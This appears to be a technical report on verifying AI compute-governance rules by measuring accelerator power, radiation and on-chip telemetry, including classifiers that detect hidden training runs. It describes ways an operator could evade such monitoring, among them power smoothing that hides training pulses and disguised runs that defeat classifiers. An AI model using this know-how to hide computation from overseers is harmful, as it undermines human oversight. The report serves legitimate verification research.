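# Physical-layer inspection of accelerator hardware for AI oversight

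## Why an outside inspector would measure AI hardware

Physical-layer inspection of AI hardware means working out what AI chips are doing from physical measurements, such as the power they draw, the radiation they give off or their temperature readings. Researchers have proposed it mainly to check whether AI developers obey rules on their most powerful systems. The field is young, and many of the tools it needs are still unbuilt or untested.

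The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They do two main kinds of AI work. In training, hundreds or thousands of accelerators process a large body of data for weeks or months to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In inference, accelerators run the finished model to answer users' requests. The same chip can usually do either, and it can also run non-AI jobs such as climate simulations. The job a chip is running is called its workload.

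Suppose a rule limits large training runs. A company with 30,000 accelerators declares that it uses them only to serve users, and an outside inspector has to find out whether this is true. The inspector can't rely on a list of running jobs from the company's computers, because the company administers them and can change what they report. Reading the program code and the weights would be more reliable, but these are the company's most valuable secrets, and between rival states they could be among a government's most closely guarded ones. A sensor on the power supply doesn't need access to the code or the weights, but it gives far less information, and much of the research is about how much less. This report calls the inspector the verifier, the company the operator, and the company's statement about its chips a declaration.

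### Rules that count operations

Rules of this kind usually rest on a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which obligations begin. Most thresholds count the arithmetic operations in a whole training run, but a rule can also limit operations per second (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations in total (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

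State law still uses the same threshold. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers general-purpose models above 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Most of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and outside analysts at that time thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026, which brought it into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

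Illinois adopted the 10²⁶ figure in July 2026, but its law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and the audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act also uses a compute threshold. Congress may still override the state rules. A House draft would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

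Under California's law, developers count their own training compute. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) advises companies to analyze for themselves whether they meet the threshold. Illinois will add a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A dishonest operator could leave a training run out of the count.

California's broad definition also makes the training total harder to check by measurement. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many trial answers, and software then adjusts the weights towards the ones that score well. Producing those answers counts towards the training total, even though it is inference and physically much the same work as serving users.

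### From chip logs to outside sensors

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) described oversight as a problem between a "Verifier" and a "Prover" that might cheat, but only if it could still appear compliant. Shavit proposed three measures. Firmware on each chip would save the weights in its memory at random moments and store a hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint, of each snapshot. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run (data, settings, intermediate weights), and the verifier could test whether that transcript leads to the fingerprinted weights. Chip-producing countries would track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could train on a stockpile unknown to the verifier.

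The verifier need not inspect every chip. If a share *q* of the chips carries evidence of a forbidden run, then inspecting *s* chips at random finds at least one of them with probability

$$p = 1-(1-q)^s, \qquad q = \frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right).$$

The fraction in *q* is the smallest share of the operator's *C* chips that could do *H* operations in *T* days, if each chip does *a* operations a day. The bracket is the probability that a chip saved at least one snapshot in a monitoring period of *T*ₘ days, at an average of *f* snapshots a day. Large runs are easy to catch this way. Shavit's estimates use NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, spread over a year, occupies at least 4,030 H100s. If the operator owns 100,000 of them, 60 inspections in the year give a 90% chance of detection. For a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language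 model, the verifier would need about 24,300 inspections.

Shavit acknowledged a gap in the scheme. Accelerators also do scientific computing, and there was no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or running an exempt job. Until someone found one, some chips would have to stay outside the scheme, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator let the verifier monitor.

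*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one government could confirm that another's known data centres were not carrying out a large training run, preferably without seeing any code. One of Scher and Thiergart's suggestions was to record power draw, network traffic and utilisation with external sensors and use those measurements to classify the workload. They were not very confident in this method because they expected that an operator with a state's resources could afford to defeat many such classifiers.

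Scher and Thiergart thought that brief access to code might make the method more robust. An inspector reads the code of an approved job while recording the chip's power, keeps the recording as a baseline, and afterwards compares only the power. If the pattern drifts too far from the baseline, the inspector returns and reads the code again. This signature check needs no examples of forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart also thought the threshold, which is based on the size of a training run, was unlikely to remain a good enough proxy for danger, because better algorithms need less computation and because risk may come from later training or from inference.

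According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification for this: security features built into the chips (one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism), taps on the network between chips, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

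Strictly speaking, only the analog sensors, which record power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, take physical measurements. A network tap is also attached to the hardware, but it copies digital data, and the on-chip features produce signed logs. The power sensor inside a chip is harder to classify. It measures something physical, but its reading reaches the verifier through the chip's own electronics and the operator's software, so it has the same trust problems as the on-chip features.

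Baker and colleagues would have a verifier use the sensors to estimate how much computing the chips did in total, then check whether the declared work explains nearly all of it. Training runs commonly reach half of an H100's peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 2.3 million chip-days. If the company with 30,000 accelerators uses H100s, it has 2.7 million chip-days in 90 days, so the verifier can rule out such a run by showing that 15% of them went to other work. Over a year the company has almost 11 million, and the verifier has to account for about 79%.

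Sensors alone cannot show that a declared training run produced the declared model, so Baker and colleagues pair them with trusted chips that re-run random segments of the declared work. They treat simple workload classification only as a supplement because it is too coarse for rules that forbid particular kinds of training. Their scheme covers only operations on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, and they expect that smaller deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. Other proposals rely on such devices to varying degrees, and four of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include off-chip verification.

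### Where the instrument sits and what it can answer

| Place | What the instrument reads | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the chip | Telemetry, meaning the chip's readings of its own power, temperature and utilisation; on NVIDIA GPUs, software gets them through a library called NVML | The chip's maker designs the sensor, and the operator runs the software that passes the readings on |
| Supply cable | Current into one accelerator or server, with a probe clamped around the cable | The verifier can own the probe, but the operator has to let it in |
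| Rack or building | Power of many machines together, with electricity meters | Normally the operator or the electricity company; a verifier can seal these meters or add its own |
| Air nearby | Magnetic fields and radio emissions, with a coil or antenna | The verifier can own it, and it needs no connection to the power supply |

The further a power meter is from the chip, the more other equipment it measures as well. A few standard meters may cover a whole data centre, as Baker and colleagues note, but the verifier then has to estimate and subtract the power used by ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. Measuring each accelerator precisely avoids this, but may require redesigning the servers to fit thousands of small sensors between the chips and their power supplies.

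A verifier would not fully control its own probe, because the probe would spend months in the operator's building. Baker and colleagues therefore want tamper-evident housings, cameras, and inspections to confirm that all the power passes through the meter. The operator, in turn, worries that the probe is a spying device. To address this, they propose simple designs that both sides have vetted, with no internet connection. Inspectors would read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, a practice borrowed from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

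A reading most easily shows whether a chip is busy, and a meter on each server's power supply is usually enough for that. In the example, knowing that a chip is busy isn't enough for the verifier, because a chip that serves users is busy too. To find out what kind of work the chip is doing, the verifier needs either a signature check or a classifier, which is a statistical model that learns from labelled recordings.

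A verifier can estimate how much work a chip has done by multiplying its power by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy and adding up the result over time. But that efficiency varies with the workload. Baker and colleagues warn that the outcome may be a "menu of options", with one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was doing inference. To apply a rule with a 10²⁶-operation threshold, the verifier therefore needs to know both the kind of work and the amount. Identifying which model a chip is running takes much finer detail and comes closest to the operator's secrets. A chip's location matters mostly for export controls, and the verifier can estimate it roughly from how long the chip takes to answer servers at known places.

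### Detection rates and false alarms

Accuracy, the share of all recordings that a detector labels correctly, is the simplest score for a detector but can be a poor guide for a verifier. Suppose a verifier has 1,000 power recordings, of which 20 come from hidden computation (work that the operator ran but did not declare) and 980 from permitted work. The detector flags 18 of the 20 and 49 of the 980. Its detection rate is 18/20, or 90%, and its false-alarm rate is 49/980, or 5%, but 49 of its 67 alarms are false. Its accuracy is 94.9%, lower than the 98% that a detector would score if it never raised an alarm.

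Large training runs last for months, so the verifier has many chances to detect them. If the recordings are independent, even a detector that recognises hidden training only one time in ten has a 96% chance of flagging it at least once in 30 recordings. But with a false-alarm rate of 5%, 30 recordings of a chip doing permitted work have a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm. With a rate of 0.1%, that chance falls to 3%. A very low false-alarm rate therefore probably matters more than a high detection rate. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence, because a permitted job with an unusual power pattern is likely to look unusual every day.

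The number of false alarms a verifier can tolerate depends on what follows each alarm. Baker and colleagues list responses in order of increasing severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the computing cluster, and partial penalties. A verifier can tolerate a fair number of false alarms if each leads only to a question, but not if each shuts down a data centre.

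## How computation becomes visible as power and radiation

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off, and every switch moves electric charge. The wires and transistor inputs that a logic gate drives act as a tiny capacitor, a component that stores charge. To turn a 0 into a 1, the gate charges this capacitor from the power supply, and to turn it back, the gate drains the charge away. Charging a capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* takes an energy of *CV*² from the supply. Half of it becomes heat during charging and the other half when the charge drains. Added up over all the gates and clock cycles, this gives the standard law for a chip's power:

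$$P = \alpha C V^2 f + P_{\text{stat}}.$$

*P* is the power in watts, *C* the total capacitance of the chip's logic, *V* the supply voltage and *f* the clock frequency in cycles per second. The activity factor α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of *C* that charges in an average cycle. The first term is the dynamic power. The static power, *P*ₛₜₐₜ, is present whether or not the chip is computing, and comes from current leaking through transistors that are nominally off and from fixed loads such as cooling.

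The activity factor depends on the data. A circuit switches few wires when it multiplies the same two numbers repeatedly. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports GPU measurements in which energy depended less on the values in a matrix than on how much they changed from one row or column to the next.

A verifier wants to know about operations, not clock cycles, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, rewrite the law. If the chip completes *N* operations per cycle, its rate of operations is *F* = *Nf*. Substituting *f* = *F*/*N* gives

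$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t), \qquad r = \frac{\alpha C V^2}{N}.$$

Here *r* is the energy per operation in joules, and the overhead *P*₀ is the static power plus any other draw that doesn't come from computing. At a fixed voltage, *r* doesn't depend on the clock frequency, but in practice chips raise the voltage along with the clock. Supply voltages vary by roughly 10% either way, and since *r* scales with the square of the voltage, this alone can change *r* by a factor of about 1.5.

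Take an A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU with a power limit of 400 W. Suppose it does 250 trillion operations a second at 1 picojoule (10⁻¹² joules) each, with 80 W of overhead:

$$P = (10^{-12} \times 250 \times 10^{12}) + 80 = 330\ \text{W}.$$

The numbers in this example are realistic. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 63 and 96 W on an idle A100, depending on how recently it had run a workload. For matrix multiplication with 16-bit numbers, they measured 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules per operation, including overhead, compared with 1.3 picojoules in the example.

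### The phases of training and inference

An accelerator does arithmetic and fetches data from its memory at the same time, and the slower of the two limits its speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual test for which is slower, which is the number of operations a job does per byte it fetches. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations and fetch about 2 trillion bytes a second, so its threshold is 156 operations per byte. Arithmetic limits jobs above that threshold, while jobs below it leave the arithmetic units idle part of the time as they wait for data.

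Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip performs two operations per weight: it multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, so, counting only the weights, the chip does about one operation per byte for each token in the batch it processes together. The batch size therefore largely determines which side of the threshold a phase falls on.

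A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. The backward pass works back through the model's layers to calculate the gradient, which gives the direction each weight should change to reduce the error. Finally, the optimizer update changes the weights. In a large language model, arithmetic normally limits the speed of the first two phases, because the chip uses each weight it fetches for thousands of tokens.

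The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it calculates two gradients for each layer, one for the layer's weights and one for its inputs. The preceding layer uses the input gradient to calculate its own gradients. Each gradient takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. The total is therefore six operations per weight per token, two forward and four backward, as *TESSERA v2* (2026) sets out. By this count, training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws.

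Measured times fit the two-to-one ratio between the backward and forward passes. Braga, Kemme and colleagues timed six language models on A100s in *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026). The forward pass took 29–34% of each training step, the backward pass 58–65%, and the weight update and synchronisation between chips 3–11%.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the ratio to make a stronger claim, that training must use three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. The factor of three is right for operations but doubtful for energy, because it assumes that *r* is the same for training and inference. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded GPU power during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. In the inference runs, energy per output token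 fell by a factor of 17 to 72 when the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 256. That variation is too large for the factor of three to be a safe rule for energy.

The optimizer update does little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves. The common optimizer AdamW does only about a dozen operations per weight and keeps two running averages for each one, according to *MuonIO* (2026). The chip has to read the weight, its gradient and both averages, then write back everything except the gradient. At four bytes per value, it moves 28 bytes per weight and does about half an operation per byte, which is hundreds of times below the A100's threshold. *NOVAK* (2026) also identifies memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, as the bottleneck for optimizers of this type.

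Power falls when the arithmetic units are mostly waiting. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current into one NVIDIA H200 and found a brief, deep dip at the optimizer update. This dip was the clearest sign of training in their recordings, because inference has no optimizer update. It does not necessarily follow every backward pass, because developers often add up gradients from several small batches before each weight update.

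Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once. A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives about 1,000 operations per byte, so arithmetic is the limit. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time and must read its weights from memory again for each token. For a single user, this gives about one operation per byte. Serving 100 users together raises it to about 100, still below the threshold at which arithmetic becomes the limit on an A100, and each user's stored context adds further memory traffic.

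*The xPU-athalon* (2026) compared several makers' accelerators running the same small Llama model. Decode typically drew 50–60% of the power of prefill on NVIDIA's GPUs and 75% on SambaNova's hardware, while the two phases drew the same power on Cerebras's. They were also nearly equal on the laptop GPU and small embedded module in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), because memory traffic uses a lot of energy. During decode, *F* falls but *r* rises, and the chip's design determines how far these changes cancel out. A verifier therefore can't assume that memory-limited work always draws little power.

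### Why a large training run pulses

A large training run divides each batch among thousands of accelerators. Each accelerator computes gradients from its own share of the text, and then all of them exchange and average the results, so every copy of the model makes the same update. The run is synchronous because no chip can begin the next step until the exchange is finished.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), which has co-authors from OpenAI and NVIDIA, presents production data from training runs at Microsoft. A chip can draw close to its rated maximum power while it computes and close to its idle power while it communicates. Because all the chips switch between the two together, their power swings add up instead of averaging out, and can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts in the largest runs.

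The length of a cycle follows from the six-operation rule. Suppose 10,000 H100s train a model with 70 billion weights on batches of 12 million tokens. One step takes 6 × 70 billion × 12 million operations, or about 5 × 10¹⁸. At half their peak speed, the chips do about that many operations a second, so the power rises and falls about once a second. A model six times larger would need about six seconds per step on the same chips. In the recording that Choukse and colleagues analysed, the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second (hertz).

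How far the power falls is less certain. *EasyRider* (2026) says that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) assumes an average drop of only 30% in its model of the electricity grid, with computing taking up 55–80% of each cycle. Differences in how well software sends results while the chips are still computing probably explain part of the gap.

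The pulse is not perfectly regular. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow a whole run for seconds to hours (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). Faster fluctuations of 5 to 30 hertz may also appear within the high-power part of the cycle (*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, 2026). The run also saves a copy of its weights from time to time, and power drops during each save.

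Inference usually has no shared rhythm, because a server adds and removes requests at every decode step and separate servers don't have to wait for each other, so the trace depends heavily on when users send requests. But Wang and colleagues found a regular cycle when they kept a fixed number of requests running, because requests of similar length started and finished together and were then replaced by new ones at the same time. A regular pulse is therefore evidence of synchronised work, which is usually but not always training.

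### Magnetic fields and radio emissions

An electric current creates a magnetic field, and when the current changes, the changing field produces a voltage in a nearby loop of wire. Gargiulo and Kulp used this effect to measure a GPU's current without touching the circuit. They clamped a flexible coil around the GPU's positive supply wires. If the coil had also enclosed the return wires, the fields from the opposite currents would have largely cancelled. The probe responds to changes between 34 hertz and 30 megahertz, so it can't measure the steady level of the current.

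A rapidly alternating current also emits radio waves. A circuit that switches at a frequency *f* radiates at *f* and its multiples, called harmonics. An A100's clock runs at up to 1.41 gigahertz, so it can emit at 1.41 gigahertz, 2.82 gigahertz and so on. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier might measure the clock speed this way, using an antenna beside the rack. The verifier could then look up the corresponding voltage, which would remove one of the unknowns in *r*.

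How an emission weakens with distance depends on its wavelength, λ = *c*/*f*, where *c* is the speed of light and *f* is the emission's frequency. If the source is much smaller than the wavelength, the near field extends roughly λ/2π from the source. Most of the field's energy there stays around the conductor. The magnetic field of a small current loop falls with the cube of distance in this region, so doubling a sensor's distance cuts the signal to an eighth. In the far field, which lies beyond this region, the energy travels outwards as radio waves. Their field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so doubling the distance only halves it.

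The near field of a 1.41-gigahertz clock ends about 3.4 centimetres from the source. Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the information about AI workloads below about 20 kilohertz, and at that frequency the near field extends 2.4 kilometres. Any sensor in the building is therefore in the near field for these signals and has to sit close to the cable. An antenna across the room can still pick up the clock, and if the workload changes the strength of the clock's emission, that emission also carries the slower workload pattern, as an AM radio signal carries speech. In a data hall, though, the antenna would pick up emissions from many chips at once.

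### The inverse problem

The power law predicts the power of a known workload, but a verifier can't use it to work out a unique workload from a power reading. A meter gives one number at each moment, while the equation has three unknowns, which are the operation rate, the energy per operation, and the overhead. The A100 at 330 W may be doing 250 trillion operations a second at 1 picojoule each with 80 W of overhead, 125 trillion at 2 picojoules with the same overhead, or 270 trillion at 1 picojoule with 60 W of overhead. Kimpson and colleagues, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, use this ambiguity to calculate a bound on hidden computation.

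Higher power doesn't necessarily mean more work. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which an A100 ran the same matrix multiplication on random values and on fixed values. With random values, it drew 67% more power but ran about 4% slower. Power can also stop responding to the workload once a GPU reaches its power limit. In tests by Wang and colleagues, heavier loads beyond that point took longer but hardly raised the power reading.

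A recording over time contains more clues than a single reading, such as the dip at the optimizer update and the pulse of a synchronous run. However, the pulse detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* also responds to other jobs with a similar cycle, and a training run may not pulse at the meter if the operator smooths its power. Operators have good reasons to do this, because large swings can damage generators and destabilise the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with 83,000 GPUs where engineers smoothed the power with filler computation. This removed the training pulses from the power trace and slowed the job by less than 3%.

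## Readings taken on the chip

Recent NVIDIA GPUs measure their own power, so a verifier can get a first set of readings without installing any equipment. Software gets them through NVML, usually using nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that comes with the GPU's driver. NVML gives the power in watts, the chip's temperature, the clock speeds of its processor and memory, the amount of memory in use, and the traffic between the GPU and the rest of the server. It also gives two utilisation figures, which are easy to misread. GPU utilisation is the percentage of time the GPU was running any program, so it can be 100% while most of the arithmetic units are idle. Memory utilisation is the percentage of time the GPU was reading or writing its memory, regardless of the amount of data.

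These figures contain no code, weights or training data, so an operator reveals relatively little by sharing them. But they are coarse, and the operator's own software delivers them.

### Errors and gaps in the power reading

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, took several GPUs apart to see how the power sensor works. The supply current passes through a resistor of a few thousandths of an ohm, and a small monitoring chip measures the voltage across it. That voltage divided by the resistance gives the current, and the current times the supply voltage gives the power. Cards from Fermi, the oldest generation they examined, had no such resistor, and any power reading from them was an estimate based on the activity of the chip's circuits.

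The researchers tested more than 70 GPUs, including ten A100s and ten H100s. Their test program switched a GPU between high and low power at intervals they could choose. For the cards on their own bench, they also put a separate meter, which took 5,000 readings a second, between the power supply and the GPU.

At steady power, most of the built-in sensors agreed with the external meter to within 5%. NVIDIA's documentation at the time specified ±5 watts, which is much stricter for a large GPU. A 5% error on an H100 drawing 700 W is 35 W. A percentage error makes physical sense because a resistor's tolerance is a percentage of its value. The NVML documentation that Kimpson and colleagues consulted in October 2026 gives ±5%, but only for the Fermi and Kepler generations, which are more than a decade old. It gives no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter, which adds up power over time.

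The error in reported power differed from card to card, even within the same model, but on each card the reported power rose almost exactly in proportion to the real power. A verifier can therefore trust a comparison between two recordings from the same GPU, which is what a signature check needs. Comparing two different GPUs is riskier unless the verifier has calibrated both against an external meter.

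On the A100 and H100, timing is a bigger problem than the sensor's accuracy. Both GPUs produce a new power value every 100 milliseconds, but each value averages only 25 of those milliseconds and misses the other 75. Yang and colleagues found this by running a load that repeated about every 100 milliseconds. A sensor that averaged over the whole interval would show a constant middle value, as the RTX 3090, a gaming GPU, did. The A100's reading drifted up and down instead, and in simulations of sensors with different averaging windows, one of about 25 milliseconds matched it best.

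The effect on short measurements is large. When the researchers ran the same brief program repeatedly on an A100, the reported power varied between 80 and 200 W. When they measured the energy use of nine ordinary benchmark programs on an RTX 3090 and an A100, a single run of each gave an average error of 39%. Repeating the runs with varied timing and correcting for the sensor's delay reduced the error to about 5%, roughly the sensor's own error.

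A verifier can't rerun an operator's job with varied timing, but over months it mostly doesn't have to. The job's cycle and the sensor's normally drift relative to each other, so the 25-millisecond windows eventually cover every part of the job. But if the job's cycle divides almost evenly into 100 milliseconds, as on a server that completes 20 decode steps a second, the sensor might measure the same part of the step for a long time. Ten readings a second are enough to trace the slow cycle of a large training run, but they miss most of the fine detail an external probe can record.

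Newer drivers have changed the meaning of the power reading more than its quality. Until 2023, nvidia-smi gave a single power figure. Drivers after version 530 give an "average" and an "instant" figure. On the H100, the first is averaged over one second and the second over 25 milliseconds. On the A100, the window was 25 milliseconds with every driver that Yang and colleagues tried. On many other recent GPUs, the default window was one second before version 530, 100 milliseconds in that version, and one second again afterwards. A verifier comparing recordings from before and after an update could easily mistake the change in averaging for a change in the workload. The reading still updates about ten times a second, according to van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues. Their paper, *PowerSensor3* (2025), takes this figure from Yang and colleagues.

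The GH200 combines a GPU and a CPU in one package. Its "instant" GPU reading rose even when only the CPU was working, so it apparently covers the whole package. The GPU's share of the reading also reflected only 20 of every 100 milliseconds.

### Recognising training from nine readings a second

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari tested what a classifier can do with data this coarse. They recorded nine NVML readings once a second: power, temperature, the two clock speeds, the two utilisation figures, the memory in use, and the traffic to and from the server. Polling these readings doesn't measurably slow the GPU. The data cover 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre GPU. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency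 mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. Most runs were short, and the average was about five minutes of GPU time.

The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second pieces and calculated 166 statistics for each, including the average power, how fast memory use grows, and how closely the power resembles its own value a few seconds earlier. A random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among decision trees (400 in this case), labelled each piece as training or something else. On runs it had not learned from, it labelled 98.2% of the pieces correctly. It identified 98.9% of the training pieces and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the rest as training.

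The 1,404 runs covered only about 150 different workloads, so the classifier had been trained on other runs of most of the programs it was tested on. Rahman and Tajdari therefore also left all the runs of one workload at a time out of the training data and tested on those. Accuracy on ordinary workloads was still 97.6%, so the classifier had not simply memorised particular programs.

A rule based only on the number of operations per byte would fail to separate training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training jobs on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. Prefill sometimes matched training almost exactly, which is unsurprising, since arithmetic limits the speed of both. The classifier therefore has to use how the readings change over time. It probably can't use the repeating pattern of training steps when a step takes a second or less, because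 one reading a second is too slow to trace it.

Accuracy on a new chip depended on which GPUs the classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on one data-centre GPU was consistently more than 90% accurate on other data-centre models, but one trained on a consumer GPU often got fewer than half of the data-centre recordings right. Classifiers trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth were more than 99% accurate on ordinary workloads, whichever model was left out. So a verifier with recordings from a good range of NVIDIA hardware could probably cover a new NVIDIA model without starting again. This tested new hardware more than new software, since many of the same programs ran on several GPUs.

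Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020, and they leave Google's TPUs, Amazon's AI chips, and AMD's and Huawei's GPUs to future work. A verifier therefore can't assume that the 98.2% accuracy on NVIDIA's readings would carry over to a data centre that uses TPUs.

The NVIDIA data is also limited. Every run used a single server with at most eight GPUs. None of the inference runs served many users at once, which is the workload that the company with 30,000 accelerators declares, so the company's false-alarm rate could be quite different from 3.06%. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among the training runs, and a 30-second segment from the phase in which the model generates trial answers could look just like ordinary inference. The classifier was between 43% and 87% accurate on the hardest deliberately disguised training runs, which were of kinds it had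 not learned from.

### Three false alarms for every true one

Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 chips, 10 of them training and 990 doing permitted work. It takes one 30-second sample from each chip, and the classifier performs exactly as it did in the test.

| | Chips training | Chips doing other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.9 | 30.3 | 40.2 |
| No alarm | 0.1 | 959.7 | 959.8 |
| All chips | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

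The verifier gets about 40 alarms, of which 10 are true and 30 are false. In general, if a share π of the chips is training, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

With π = 0.01, *d* = 0.989 and *f* = 0.0306, 25% of alarms are true. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.4% of alarms were true, but more than half of their recordings were of training. Training would make up a much smaller share of recordings in a data centre where hidden training is rare.

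At the same detection rate, half of the alarms would be true if the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, and nine in ten would be true if it fell to 0.11%. The classifier gives a probability of training for each piece, so a verifier can reduce false alarms by acting only on high probabilities, but it would then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari don't report how much more.

Large runs are easier to find than this example suggests, because thousands of chips train at once. In the data centre with 30,000 accelerators, permitted work alone would set off about 920 alarms in each round of readings. If 4,030 of the chips were training, as in Shavit's example of a year-long run, the verifier would see about 4,780 alarms. That difference would be obvious if false alarms were scattered at random among the chips. But a company may run the same inference program on thousands of chips, and if that program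 resembles training, all of those chips will set off alarms together.

### Detailed counters and estimates of total operations

GPUs can also count much finer events than those NVML reports. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, a tool for finding out why code is slow, reads detailed performance counters for each kernel, one of the small programs that make up a GPU job. In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use such counters to check a model's size during inference. According to the paper's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, the method takes a claim about the model's minimum or maximum size and searches for a model that would violate the claim but still be consistent with the counter readings. If it finds one, the claim fails the check. The tests used claims 25% above and 25% below the true size, and the code ran on two gaming GPUs and the H100.

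No one has shown that NVML's nine readings can support a check of this kind, and collecting the detailed counters greatly slows the work. Rahman and Tajdari report that it adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. No operator would accept that for all of its work, but a verifier might profile small samples instead. Profiling 0.1% of the work would raise the total running time by only 1.2–5.3%. However, the operator's software would have to start the profiler, so the operator would know which parts of the work the verifier was about to examine.

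Since legal thresholds count operations, a verifier would also like to turn telemetry into a number of operations. A researcher working with two V100s, an older NVIDIA data-centre model, tried this on small language models. The estimate is the power law from the previous section, added up over time and solved for the number of operations *N*:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{E - P_{\text{o}}\,t - e_{\text{m}}D - e_{\text{l}}L}{e_{\text{op}}}.$$

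*E* is the energy the GPUs used above their idle level, as measured by their own sensors, and *t* is how long the job took. *P*ₒ is the fixed extra power that any job draws. *D* is the data moved to and from memory, *L* is the data moved between the two GPUs, and *e*ₘ and *e*ₗ are the energy needed to move each unit of that data. After the subtractions, the numerator should be the energy used for arithmetic. Dividing it by the energy per operation, *e*ₒₚ, gives the number of operations.

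The researcher trained models in 88 configurations of size, shape and batch size, fitted the constants on two-thirds of them and tested the estimate on the rest, repeating this for 200 random splits. The median error was 15.1%. Dropping both data terms, leaving only power and time, reduced it to 12.9%, which helps verification because an external power meter can measure energy but can't count bytes inside a chip. Replacing the formula with a small neural network reduced the error to 10.4%. Deliberate attempts to distort the estimate raised the median error to about 25%.

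The median error was 10.4%, so half of the estimates were off by more than that. An estimate of 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations could not settle whether a run had crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. Conditions were also favourable, because every job was language-model training in the same 16-bit format on the same two chips, so the energy per operation could vary less than in a working data centre. The errors would not necessarily average out over a larger run. If 10,000 chips run the same program and the verifier has the wrong energy per operation for it, the estimate is wrong in the same direction for all of them.

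### Who reads the counters

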